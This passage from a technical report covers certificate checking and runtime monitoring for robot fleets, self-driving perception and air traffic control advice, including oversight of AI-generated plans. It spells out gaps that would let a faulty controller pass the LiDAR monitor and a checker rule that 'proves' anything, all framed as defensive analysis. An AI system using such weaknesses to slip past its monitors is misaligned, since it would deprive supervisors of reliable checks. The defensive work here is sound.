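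The project also developed a certificate for lane lines, which contains a camera image and the curves that the controller identified as the lines. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel, are the right distance apart and match markings in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver assistance program, the monitor caught several errors. It also rejected some frames because the paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which Jackson and colleagues consider too slow for a production car.

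A further version adds LiDAR readings to show that the lines lie on the ground, because a Tesla had apparently mistaken a reflection on a concrete barrier for a lane line. The monitor correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. But the controller supplies the position of the ground without evidence, so the program that finds the ground remains in the trusted base.

In *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the paper, Chow, Richmond and colleagues tested the LiDAR certificate only on the car, and the lane certificate both on the car and in simulation. The project page of CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, also reports successful LiDAR tests in the driving simulator CARLA. Two more theses describe tests of both monitors. *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception via physical testing* (Wang, 2020) reports success in simple scenarios and leaves complex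 ones to future research. *Certified Control in autonomous vehicles with visual lane finding and LiDAR* (Chow, 2021) gives examples from real driving data, the robot car and simulation in which the monitors detected unsafe situations. These tests show that the design can work, but not how often it would brake unnecessarily or miss an obstacle in traffic.

### What the proof of the monitor leaves out

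Jackson and colleagues verified the LiDAR monitor in two steps. First they proved by hand that the program enforces its written rules. Then they argued that the rules exclude obstacles above a certain size, using a lemma about gaps. They proved the lemma and also checked it with the automatic solver Z3 for rows of fewer than 100 readings.

The second step has four gaps. The paper doesn't mention them, but they follow from its published rules:

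1. The certificate lists the heights of the rows separately from the readings, and no rule requires a row of readings for every height. A certificate that lists heights from the top to the bottom of the lane but contains no readings at all passes every check.
2. The stopping distance and the largest permitted gap are part of the certificate. A faulty controller can permit gaps as wide as the lane, and the monitor will apply that limit.
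3. Readings may lie slightly above or below the height of their row. If rows are 30 centimetres apart and readings may deviate by 5, the paper rules out obstacles taller than 35 centimetres. But one reading can be 5 centimetres too high and the one below it 5 centimetres too low, which leaves room for an obstacle 40 centimetres tall.
4. The readings have to span the lane only at the stopping distance. They all start at the sensor, so closer to the car they cover a much narrower strip. With a lane 3.7 metres wide and a stopping distance of 96 metres, the strip is only about 40 centimetres wide at a distance of 10 metres. The certificate can be valid even if a pedestrian is standing there, one metre to the side of the car's path.

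All four have remedies. The monitor can count the rows, keep its own copy of every limit, and allow for the deviation twice. To protect the pedestrian, it can require readings across a wider angle and also accept readings that leave the lane before hitting anything. A computer-checked proof of the second step would have exposed the missing readings and the wrong height, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the rules. It might not have exposed the other two, because its assumptions could include the controller's limits and its definition of the lane could be the strip that the readings cover.

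Jackson and colleagues do acknowledge other limits. The monitor can't tell a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and it can miss tall, thin objects. The LiDAR unit scans in only 16 rows, so a horizontal barrier at a car park could fall between two of them. The architecture also still relies on the sensors, the monitor, the low-level controller and the actuators that steer and brake.

### Runtime assurance

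In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 above the Arizona desert. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a primary controller and a backup takes over when necessary.

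The primary controller can be a pilot, a neural network or anything else that nobody has verified to a high standard. Engineers verify only the monitor and the backup, and they don't have to repeat the proof when they change the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this doesn't justify using a primary controller that nobody has any confidence in.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but at 100 miles per hour it inevitably will. If a vehicle moves at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a* and takes *t* seconds to react, it needs a distance of

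*v* · *t* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A robot that moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and reacts in half a second needs 3 metres to stop. It travels one of those metres before it starts braking, so a slow check means the monitor has to intervene earlier.

Simplex, a general design of this kind, runs a simple, carefully verified controller alongside a complex one. It switches to the simple controller at the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which that controller can still keep the machine safe. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) points out that the recovery region in Simplex is usually very conservative,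 which restricts the complex controller more than necessary.

Zhong and colleagues designed Safe-visor for machines with random disturbances, such as a car following another whose speed changes unpredictably. A program they call a supervisor checks every command from the unverified controller and replaces any that breaks the safety rules with the command most likely to keep the machine safe. The safety guarantee is a probability, and the rules can depend on what has happened so far as well as on the current state.

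These designs make different parts of the machine trustworthy, so the choice depends mainly on where errors are most likely:

| Design | When it suits the job | What it trusts besides the monitor and actuators | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified Control | Interpreting the sensor data is difficult, but a few readings can justify the result | The sensors | The machine stops if the controller fails to supply evidence, even when the way is clear |
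| Simplex, Auto GCAS | The machine can measure its own state reliably, and a simple backup exists | The measured state, the backup controller and the model of the machine | An error in the measured state can mislead the monitor |
| Safe-visor | Random disturbances rule out an absolute guarantee | The same, plus the model of the disturbances | Some probability of failure remains |

A site can use more than one safeguard. In a warehouse, a checker could examine the timetable before the supervisor approves it, and a runtime monitor could enforce the delay limit afterwards.

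### When a check fails or arrives late

In one version of the lane-line system, the sensor timestamps every image. The monitor accepts an image only if it is newer than all earlier ones and at most 0.8 seconds old. It sends a stop command if a check fails or if no certificate arrives for 0.8 seconds. In tests, the monitor caught malicious controllers that proposed wrong lane lines, altered images, resent old images or sent nothing.

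The two limits add up. The monitor may accept an image that is already 0.8 seconds old and then wait another 0.8 seconds for the next certificate, so the car can drive on evidence up to 1.6 seconds old. At 70 miles per hour it covers 50 metres in that time, and the designer has to add those 50 metres to the stopping distance.

When a check fails, a warehouse robot should usually stop. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, but it can fly a safe holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues also give the example of spacecraft that move into a safe orbit. The designer has to choose the fallback in advance and show that the machine can reach it from every state in which a check might fail. GeoDiff, for example, certifies the robot's braking along with its route.

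The fallback can also cause harm where stopping is itself risky. Jackson and colleagues admit that their monitor may stop a car on a clear road because a bug prevented the controller from producing a good certificate.

Someone also has to decide when normal operation resumes. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay with the backup until a specified condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the state is safe. Unlatched systems lose less time but can switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out the actuators. A latched system is the better choice after a supervisor has approved a plan, because by the time the robots have stopped, they are no longer where the timetable places them, and the supervisor needs a new plan with a new certificate.

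### Faults in checkers

Linux can run small programs inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, after an analysis has confirmed that they are safe. The analysis rejects some safe programs because it isn't precise enough. An extension called BCF therefore lets users submit a proof, much as in the proof-carrying code of the 1990s, and a checker with about 5,000 lines of code examines it. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, tried to describe this checker formally and found 13 faults:

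| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked proof steps | 1 | The checker accepts any equation that the proof states |
| Wrong rules | 6 | A rule ignores the limited size of computer numbers |
| Missing checks | 4 | A rule accepts the wrong type of expression |
| Memory errors | 2 | The checker writes past the end of a list |

One of the wrong rules is about multiplication. In ordinary arithmetic, if 64 · 2 were less than 0 · 2, then 64 would be less than 0. But an 8-bit signed number can't be larger than 127, so a computer using such numbers gets −128 for 64 · 2, which is less than 0. The rule therefore "proves" that 64 is less than 0, and anything follows from a false statement. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that the checker accepts for every claim, true or false.

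Everyday use would not have revealed the unchecked steps, even though they made up 7.2% of all proof steps in the programs BCF's developers used for their evaluation. Correct certificates pass whether or not the checker examines those steps, so only a wrong certificate can reveal the fault.

Keel replaces the old checker and comes with a proof, written in the proof assistant Lean, that it accepts a certificate only if the safety condition holds, never misuses memory, and uses time and memory at most proportional to the size of the input. To enforce the time and memory bounds, Keel sets a limit on each before it starts and rejects the certificate if checking exceeds either limit. Despite this extra work, it is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall, mainly because it stores each expression only once.

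The part of the proof that connects the C program to its specification takes 52,398 lines, and the part about time and memory takes another 12,863. AI tools helped write both parts, so people no longer have to write proofs of this length by hand, as they did for seL4. Developers can also add rules without changing the checking program, and thirteen new rules took 633 lines in total.

A proof like this excludes wrong rules, skipped steps, memory errors and endless computation, but not errors in the assumptions it starts from. Keel still relies on the correctness of the part of Linux that formulates the safety condition, the definitions of computer arithmetic and of the C language, the assumed behaviour of certain kernel functions, the program that prints the C code, and the compiler. The verified checker for plans with durations likewise needed a separate proof for the translator that supplies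 its input.

### Evidence for the right task

AI agents now rewrite optimisation problems to make them easier to solve, but a careless change can produce a different problem. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for such changes to mixed-integer linear programs, which minimise a quantity subject to linear conditions on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. The checker accepts a rewritten model only if a certificate shows how to turn every solution of either model into a solution of the other in which that quantity is no larger, so both models have the same minimum.

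In one example, goods have to pass through two links in a row, which cost 1 and 2 to open. The agent replaces the two decisions with a single one that costs 3. The new model can't represent opening only one of the links, but doing so is never worthwhile, so RPX accepts the change.

RPX certified rewritten versions of all 240 problems in a standard collection. Checking took 0.3 seconds for the median problem and 58 seconds for the slowest. But RPX, like the certifying grounder, can't detect a rule that is missing from the original model. Bai and colleagues note that somebody has to check separately whether a model matches its description in words.

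A checker can at least make sure that a certificate belongs to the current task. RPX derives everything the certificate must prove from the two models, and Keel compares the condition assumed in the proof with the one Linux produced. The LiDAR monitor lacks this protection for its limits because it takes them from the certificate.

For a robot fleet, the checker should load the map, the starting positions and the permitted delays from a source that the planner can't change. The planner can add a fingerprint of the task data to the certificate, and the checker can compare it with the fingerprint of its own copy. The task data should include the planned start time. Otherwise, yesterday's certificate for the same job would match today, even if a forklift is now parked in the aisle.

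### Acceptance tests for a checker

Few sites can afford a proof as thorough as Keel's. RPX, for example, has 3,893 lines of code that nobody has formally verified, and its developers rely on tests. Whatever software assurance standards require, a site should run at least the following tests before a supervisor relies on a checker, and repeat them after every change:

1. **Valid certificates.** The checker must accept them in the time available, including the largest ones the site expects. Without this test, a checker that rejects everything would look perfect.
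2. **Corrupted certificates.** Change a time, a location or a proof step, or delete the last line. Some changes leave a certificate valid, so the site needs to know the right answer in each case. RPX rejected all 12,544 certificates that its developers had confirmed to be invalid. Keel processed 64 million automatically altered ones without crashing, hanging or leaking memory.
3. **Empty and incomplete certificates.** Submit a timetable with no robots, a proof with no steps and a LiDAR certificate with no readings.
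4. **Certificates for another task.** Combine a valid certificate with a different map, a different starting position or a robot that isn't in the plan. RPX rejected all 240 certificates that its developers had paired with the wrong models.
5. **Expired evidence.** Submit data that is just too old, data with a time in the future, and a certificate that the checker has already accepted once. Repeat the test with the checker's clock set wrong.
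6. **Overload and silence.** Submit a certificate that is far too large, and then none at all. The checker must give up at its limit, and the machine must go to its fallback state. RPX reports an exhausted limit separately from an invalid certificate, which tells the supervisor that it hasn't found a fault in the evidence.
7. **A second checker.** Have another team write one, run both on the same certificates and investigate every disagreement. Outside the Linux kernel, Keel and the old checker agreed on all but 16 of 1,891 certificates. Those 16 were valid, and the old checker had wrongly rejected them.

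A second checker helps only if it doesn't share the faults of the first. If two teams correctly implemented the published LiDAR rules, both programs would accept the certificate that contains no readings. The second team should start from the claim that the supervisor will read and work out for itself what a certificate must contain to support it.

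## Conflict resolution that an air traffic controller can check

An air traffic controller tells pilots which headings and altitudes to fly, so that aircraft stay apart and leave the controller's sector where the next controller expects them. Pilots must follow these instructions, which are called clearances. En route, meaning away from airports, two aircraft must usually be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one can pass directly over the other. Two aircraft on course to break both minimums at once are in conflict, and the controller has to change the path of at least one of them.

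According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), today's operational tools find conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. Research prototypes do propose a resolution, such as "turn this aircraft 10 degrees right". A controller who receives such a proposal is in a similar position to the warehouse supervisor, except that the converging aircraft, unlike the robots, can't stop while the controller thinks.

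### How long each layer leaves for approval

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divide the protection against mid-air collisions into three layers. They leave very different amounts of time for a person to check anything:

| Layer | Example | Who decides | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic separation | Eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones | Airspace designers and flight planners | Often until take-off or longer |
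| Tactical separation | A clearance to turn or climb | The controller | Minutes |
| Collision avoidance | An instruction to descend from equipment on board | The pilot | Seconds |

TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners have to carry, is the last layer of conflict resolution and mostly acts in the final minute before a possible collision. It instructs the pilot directly, without going through the controller. Its designers assumed that the pilot responds within five seconds, so nobody has time to examine evidence for an individual instruction. Engineers have to provide the evidence in advance, as a proof or test results for the whole algorithm.

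Strategic planning allows time for long certificates and slow checkers, but tactical advice needs evidence that a program can check almost instantly and, ideally, that the controller can confirm at a glance.

### The closest point of approach

Let **r** be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and **v** the velocity of B relative to A. If both fly straight at constant speed, their relative position after *t* minutes is **r** + *t***v**, and the square of their distance is

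|**r**|² + 2*t*(**r** · **v**) + *t*²|**v**|²,

where **r** · **v** stands for *r*₁*v*₁ + *r*₂*v*₂. As a function of time this is a parabola. Its slope, 2(**r** · **v**) + 2*t*|**v**|², is zero at

*t*\* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|².

If *t*\* is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart and will never be closer than they are now. Otherwise *t*\* is the time of closest approach, and inserting it into the formula for the distance gives the miss distance

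*d* = |*r*₁*v*₂ − *r*₂*v*₁| / |**v**|.

Suppose A and B fly in opposite directions at the same altitude, each at 450 knots, or 7.5 nautical miles a minute. B is 30 miles ahead of A and 4 miles to the left, so **r** = (30, 4) and **v** = (−15, 0). The closest approach comes after 450/225 = 2 minutes, at a distance of 60/15 = 4 miles. The aircraft fall below the 5-mile separation minimum after 1.8 minutes.

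TCAS starts from the same calculation. It extends both paths at constant velocity and alerts the pilot if the time to closest approach and the miss distance are both below certain thresholds.

Now let a tool propose that A turn right, away from B, by an angle *θ* without changing speed. With the new relative velocity, the formula for the miss distance simplifies to

*d* = 30 sin(*θ*/2) + 4 cos(*θ*/2).

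A turn of 7.7 degrees gives about 6 miles. A turn of 3.8 degrees would give just 5, with no margin for error.

### A direction as a certificate

A checker could recompute the miss distance, which takes only a few operations. It can also do without the formula if the tool supplies a direction **n**, a pair of numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. The checker then confirms two inequalities:

1. **n** · **r** ≥ 5
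2. **n** · **v** ≥ 0

The first means that the aircraft are now at least 5 miles apart along **n**, and the second means that this separation never shrinks. Two aircraft can't be closer together than their separation along a single direction, so they stay at least 5 miles apart as long as both fly straight.

After the 7.7-degree turn, the relative velocity is about (−14.93, 1.005). If the tool supplies **n** = (0.06, 0.99), then **n** · **r** = 1.8 + 3.96 = 5.76 and **n** · **v** ≈ 0.10, so the clearance passes. The certificate proves a separation of at least 5.76 miles, which is slightly less than the true miss distance of 6 miles but still sufficient.

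Whenever two aircraft on straight courses stay at least 5 miles apart, a suitable direction exists. If they are approaching each other, it is the direction from A to B at their closest approach, and if they are moving apart, it is the current direction from A to B. The scheme is therefore sound, complete and simple, which is possible only because the problem is so easy.

A controller could also check the claim visually. If the display keeps A fixed at the centre of a circle with a radius of 5 miles, B's path relative to A is a straight line, which must miss the circle for the claim to hold.

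A clearance also has to be safe with respect to all other traffic. In a sector with 22 aircraft, a new heading for one of them has to be checked against the other 21. Many of these checks are trivial, because the headings of two aircraft don't matter if their assigned altitudes differ by at least 1,000 feet and neither has to climb or descend. The evidence that a change of altitude is safe is therefore often simpler than the evidence for a turn.

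### What the check assumes

The calculation treats the turn as instantaneous. At 450 knots and a bank angle of 25 degrees, an aircraft turns by about 1 degree per second, so this turn takes about seven seconds, which reduces the miss distance by less than a tenth of a mile.

Delay matters far more. If A starts its turn *τ* minutes late, the miss distance is

*d* = (30 − 15*τ*) sin(*θ*/2) + 4 cos(*θ*/2).

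After half a minute the separation has fallen to 5.5 miles, and after a full minute to just under 5. The controller's decision, the radio call and the pilot's response must therefore take less than a minute in total. A tool that proposes this turn should display the latest time at which A can start it, and withdraw the proposal early enough for the pilot to act.

The speeds and positions also contain errors. If the relative position is wrong by at most *p* miles and the relative velocity by at most *q* miles per minute, the two inequalities become

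**n** · **r** − *p* ≥ 5 and **n** · **v** − *q* ≥ 0.

With errors of up to 0.2 miles and 5 knots (0.083 miles per minute), the left-hand sides are 5.56 and about 0.016, so the certificate still holds. The direction that proves the full 6 miles would fail with these errors, because it makes **n** · **v** zero and leaves no margin for error in speed. A tool should therefore choose a direction with some slack in both inequalities. With the best choice, this turn tolerates an error of about 24 knots in the relative velocity. An error that shifts the measured positions of both aircraft by the same amount cancels out, as it did for GeoDiff's robot and obstacle.

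Finally, the certificate holds only while both aircraft fly straight, so it expires when either one turns at its next waypoint. A's return to its route needs a separate certificate.

Without a time limit, the two inequalities would also reject pairs of aircraft that are closing very slowly. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers criticised a program called Hawk for treating a slower aircraft as relevant to the one behind it, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots. At that rate, an aircraft 10 miles behind takes 25 minutes to come within 5 miles. The claim should cover a period that the controller cares about, such as the time until one of the aircraft leaves the sector.

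### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the United Kingdom, trains its controllers to give clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and even if the weather or the pilot's response time varies. This is a stricter standard than avoiding a loss of separation, and Carvell and colleagues call it ensuring separation.

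They applied the same standard to two experimental programs from Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses optimisation to plan paths for all aircraft. Each program controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour examinations from NATS's basic course for new controllers, and instructors graded the results.

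Falcon never lost separation, but the assessor noted several situations in which it did not ensure safety, and graded it unsatisfactory. Hawk also kept all aircraft apart, but the assessor found one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. In August 2025, after its developers revised it, Hawk passed in controlling, planning and coordination but failed again in safety.

A supervisor who saw only a log of distances would have approved both programs. To meet the instructors' standard, a certificate has to show that aircraft stay apart under every permitted delay and error, not just along the predicted paths. The two inequalities with error bounds are certificates of this kind, but someone still has to choose bounds wide enough to cover actual winds and pilot behavior.

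### What researchers have proved about avoidance systems

NASA developed DAIDALUS, software that helps drone pilots keep their aircraft "well clear" of others, meaning outside a boundary defined by distance and time. NASA researchers specified its core algorithms mathematically and verified them with a proof assistant. DAIDALUS takes the positions and velocities of the drone and surrounding traffic, and returns alert levels and guidance on which manoeuvres to make.

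A proof about the algorithm doesn't cover its inputs. *GURU* (2026) describes a simulation in which DAIDALUS guides aircraft around falling debris, with experimental limits of 2 kilometres horizontally and 500 metres vertically. DAIDALUS evaluates only the states it receives, so the surrounding software has to represent the fragments and forecast where they will fall.

The program that runs on the aircraft may also differ from the mathematics. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verification tool for monitors that are written in a specification language called Copilot and compiled into ordinary program code. For each monitor, the tool checks that the compiled program behaves as specified. One case study is a monitor for the well-clear boundary.

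The most extensive proofs concern ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. TCAS uses handwritten rules, and even small changes to them can affect collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X uses a strategy that a computer optimised to balance safety against unnecessary alerts. The result is a lookup table that is infeasible to check directly. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table has 29,212,664 regions in a five-dimensional space, which lead to at least half a trillion cases.

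Researchers instead worked out from which states an instruction to the pilot is safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem for the simplest model in this form:

(*init* ∧ *L*) → [((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)\*] *nocol*

*L* means the current instruction is safe without any later correction, and *init* lists simple starting conditions. In each round, the pilot either receives a new instruction that passes the test ?*L* or keeps the old one. The aircraft then accelerates and moves. The star allows any number of rounds, the square brackets mean "after every possible run", and *nocol* means no collision has happened. The theorem assumes, among other things, a limit on the pilot's reaction time.

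*L* has two versions. One requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment, and the other describes the same region with inequalities that don't mention time. They are related in the same way as the condition "|**r** + *t***v**| is at least 5 for all *t*" and the formula for the miss distance. The version without time is more useful for a checker, which can insert the current numbers, but it is laborious to derive. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work with the proof assistant KeYmaera X, and presents a method that generates the inequalities automatically.

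The 2021 work also gives the other aircraft more freedom by modeling the encounter as a game in which that aircraft can act independently, for example because its pilot is confused.

These theorems cover every instruction that passes the test, but they don't prove that the ACAS X table gives only such instructions. An aircraft could evaluate the inequalities for each instruction just before the pilot receives it, much as a runtime monitor does, but it would need a fallback for instructions that fail.

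### Counterexamples in neural networks

For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes a search for regions of inputs within which a network gives consistent advice. The researchers proved consistency for 125 regions. For another 52, they could prove only that the advice does not change to certain instructions. They also found inputs for which a tiny change leads to different advice, and experts confirmed that these were real errors. Consistency does not guarantee safety, because a network could consistently give the wrong instruction.

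*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) tests whether neural networks that advise pilots always give a "safeable" instruction when one exists. An instruction is safeable in a given state if later instructions can still prevent a collision. If a network passes this test and the encounter starts in a state with a safeable instruction, the aircraft will not collide. The solver Reluplex found thousands of violations.

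Many of these may not be dangerous. In some places the requirement forces a network to switch from one instruction to another at an exact point, which no network can do reliably. The paper therefore explores a relaxed requirement that leaves out a small region where this happens. But small errors can't explain every problem. A later analysis, which *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) cites, examined an early prototype's networks together with the aircraft's motion and found the combination unsafe.

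### Do controllers accept advice that resembles their own?

Controllers often disagree about the best way to resolve a conflict. For example, one may turn the faster aircraft, while another may turn both slightly. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst have studied whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own habits, a match they call strategic conformance.

In the MUFASA project, 16 controllers received advice during simulated traffic. Some of the advice was their own earlier solutions, which the researchers had disguised so that the controllers wouldn't recognise them. The controllers accepted these solutions more often than others, agreed with them more and responded faster.

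Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the MAHALO project's larger follow-up experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that proposed a new heading for one of two conflicting aircraft.

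The experiment varied where the advice came from and how much the display showed:

| Source of the advice | What the display showed |
|---|---|
| The controller's own habits | A line for the proposed heading |
| The habits of the whole group | The line and a diagram of safe and unsafe headings |
| An optimising program that ignored the controllers' habits | The line, the diagram and a written reason with the intended miss distance |

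Each controller did 18 runs, covering all nine combinations in each of two traffic situations. The researchers had planned to generate the personal advice with machine learning, but they had too little data for each controller, so they constructed it from patterns in the controller's earlier solutions.

The source of the advice affected how often controllers accepted it, how much they agreed with it and how similar they found it to their own solution. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official report, adds that controllers often preferred personal advice but sometimes preferred the group's or the optimised solution. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded the project, also reports lower workload ratings.

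Showing more information had no strong effect overall. It seems to have mattered mainly in combination with the distance a controller preferred to keep between aircraft. Controllers whose preferred distance was close to that of the optimised advice responded as well or better when the display showed more information, and they rated the advice higher than the other controllers did.

That result suggests that designers should include the controller's preferred margin in the claim the tool certifies. The 7.7-degree turn satisfies the 5-mile rule, but a controller who likes to keep aircraft 8 miles apart will probably change it, however good the evidence. A turn of about 15.5 degrees would satisfy both distances. If each controller can set a preferred distance above the legal minimum, the tool can propose and certify a turn that meets it.

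The experiments measured whether controllers accept advice, but not whether they notice bad advice. The Italian controllers could modify a proposal but not reject it. CORDIS discusses faulty advice only as a thought experiment, in which more information should make controllers less willing to agree. A certificate is meant to have this effect, and testing it would require some proposals that break the separation rules. Personalized advice could make bad proposals harder to catch if controllers examine a familiar-looking solution less carefully.

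CORDIS points out that the tool's advice also adds work for controllers who normally devise their own solution, because they must read the proposal and compare it with their own. In the example with 1.8 minutes until the loss of separation, the comparison uses up part of the time in which the turn would still work.

### More information can be harder to use

In Procter and colleagues' study, controllers commented aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon control simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant. Falcon's display also showed its complete plans, while Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance.

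The controllers found the marked aircraft helpful because they could see why a program acted and where its reasoning went wrong. They saw benefits in Falcon's complete plans, but one controller called them "a lot to interpret". Understanding a program wasn't enough to make them trust it. They became more negative about a program each time it failed to act early on a conflict, and they could distrust an understandable and safe program if it fell short of their professional standards. These findings are preliminary and based on comments, without counts of correct decisions.

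*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how instructors and controllers can replay each conflict after an exercise to see which strategy the program chose and how the plan changed. The paper argues that this much detail would be an unnecessary burden during routine operations. With a certificate, the program can likewise check all 21 pairs in the background and display only the closest one, with its miss distance and the latest time for the turn, while keeping the full record for later review.

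### AI tools in air traffic control in December 2026

Carvell and colleagues considered ARGOS, a prototype Eurocontrol is developing, the closest system to automating controllers' decisions. As of January 2026, however, it was not in operation, and it used handwritten rules rather than recent AI methods. Hawk and Falcon still work only in simulation.

The largest recent deployment is at the strategic layer. On 21 September 2026, the FAA introduced a planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights at three airports in the Washington area. On 10 November it announced an expansion to all 22 US en route centres. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity and find flights to reroute or reschedule.

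Several people handle a recommendation before it takes effect, as Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*, explains:

1. FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace.
3. Local managers decide whether to act on them.

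According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. An error in SMART would therefore be more likely to delay flights or overload a sector than to put two aircraft directly on a collision course, although an overloaded controller has less time for each conflict.

The FAA reports that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures don't measure safety. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency explained how it had tested the tool and trained its staff. The November announcement didn't include this information.

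In their public descriptions of deployed tools, Pope and Ryan mention no evidence that would let a local manager check an individual recommendation independently, and TCAS doesn't give the pilot a certificate with its instructions. Yet the mathematics for a pair of aircraft is simple, and proofs for whole avoidance algorithms have existed for years.

A tool like SMART could easily produce part of the evidence. With each proposed set of reroutes, it could list every sector's capacity and the flights expected there in each quarter of an hour. A program could then confirm that every flight follows a continuous route through the sectors and that no sector exceeds its capacity. The list would still depend on forecasts of weather and departure times, which no checker can confirm in advance, but local managers could concentrate on whether those forecasts are plausible for their own airspace.

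## Presenting the evidence and measuring the supervisor's judgment

When a program adds up the flights in every sector, an air traffic manager can concentrate on the forecast behind the numbers. A warehouse can divide the work in the same way. A program checks everything that somebody has written down exactly, such as whether paths collide, whether the certificate belongs to the current map and whether the evidence is still valid. The supervisor judges what the program has no data about:

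- Is this the right task? The plan may bring the drums to bay 7 without a collision, although the customer has since asked for them in bay 9.
- Do the assumptions hold today? The map shows an empty aisle, but an electrician has just put up a ladder in it.
- Is now the right time? The robots may be about to fill the loading dock just before a lorry arrives.

Mistakes about the task can be fatal even when the software works as designed. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, was cleared to fly directly to a point called Rozo. As Olson recounts in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), they entered "R" into the computer that stores and follows the route, but that code belonged to a radio beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned towards the beacon while descending among mountains, and a certificate that it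 was on course for "R" would have been valid. The crew took almost a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit the terrain.

The division of questions between the program and the supervisor can change. If the site puts a sensor on the door, a program can confirm that nobody has entered the floor, and the supervisor no longer has to. Designers should have the program answer a question whenever reliable data make that possible, because every question left to the supervisor takes up some of their attention.

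Under this division, segment pictures have two uses. A supervisor can use them to repeat the collision check, which matters if the site doesn't trust its checking program. The supervisor can also see where the robots will go and notice, for example, that a path runs under the electrician's ladder. Once a site has a well-tested checker, the second use is probably more valuable.

### What the approval screen should show

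For the eight robots in the hazardous-materials warehouse, the screen could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Eight robots take 12 drums from bay 3 to bay 7. No two robots are ever in the same cell, even if some run up to two steps late. The plan also takes robot 6 off its charger. |
| Assumptions | Nobody is on the floor (you confirm this). The map from 13:40 is still correct (the site office has reported no changes). The fleet software stops all robots before any of them falls a third step behind. |
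| Check result | Passed at 14:05, using the checker's own copy of the map |
| Not checked | Whether bay 7 is the right destination, whether the drums are secure, whether the batteries will last |
| Time left | 3 minutes 40 seconds. If you don't decide, the plan lapses. |
| If you refuse | The robots stay parked and aisle 2 stays blocked. A new plan takes about 2 minutes. |

The checker should fill in this screen from data that the planner can't change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work that accounts for attackers who might tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A faulty planner that wrote its own summary could mislead the supervisor by accident.

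A single "Approve" button lets the supervisor accept the assumptions without looking at them. When only a person can confirm an assumption, the screen can have a required field for something the supervisor has to look up, such as the number of people who have signed in at the door and not signed out.

The last row matters because the supervisor must weigh the risk of approving against the consequences of refusing. If refusing requires a written report and approving takes one click, the design favours approval whatever the evidence.

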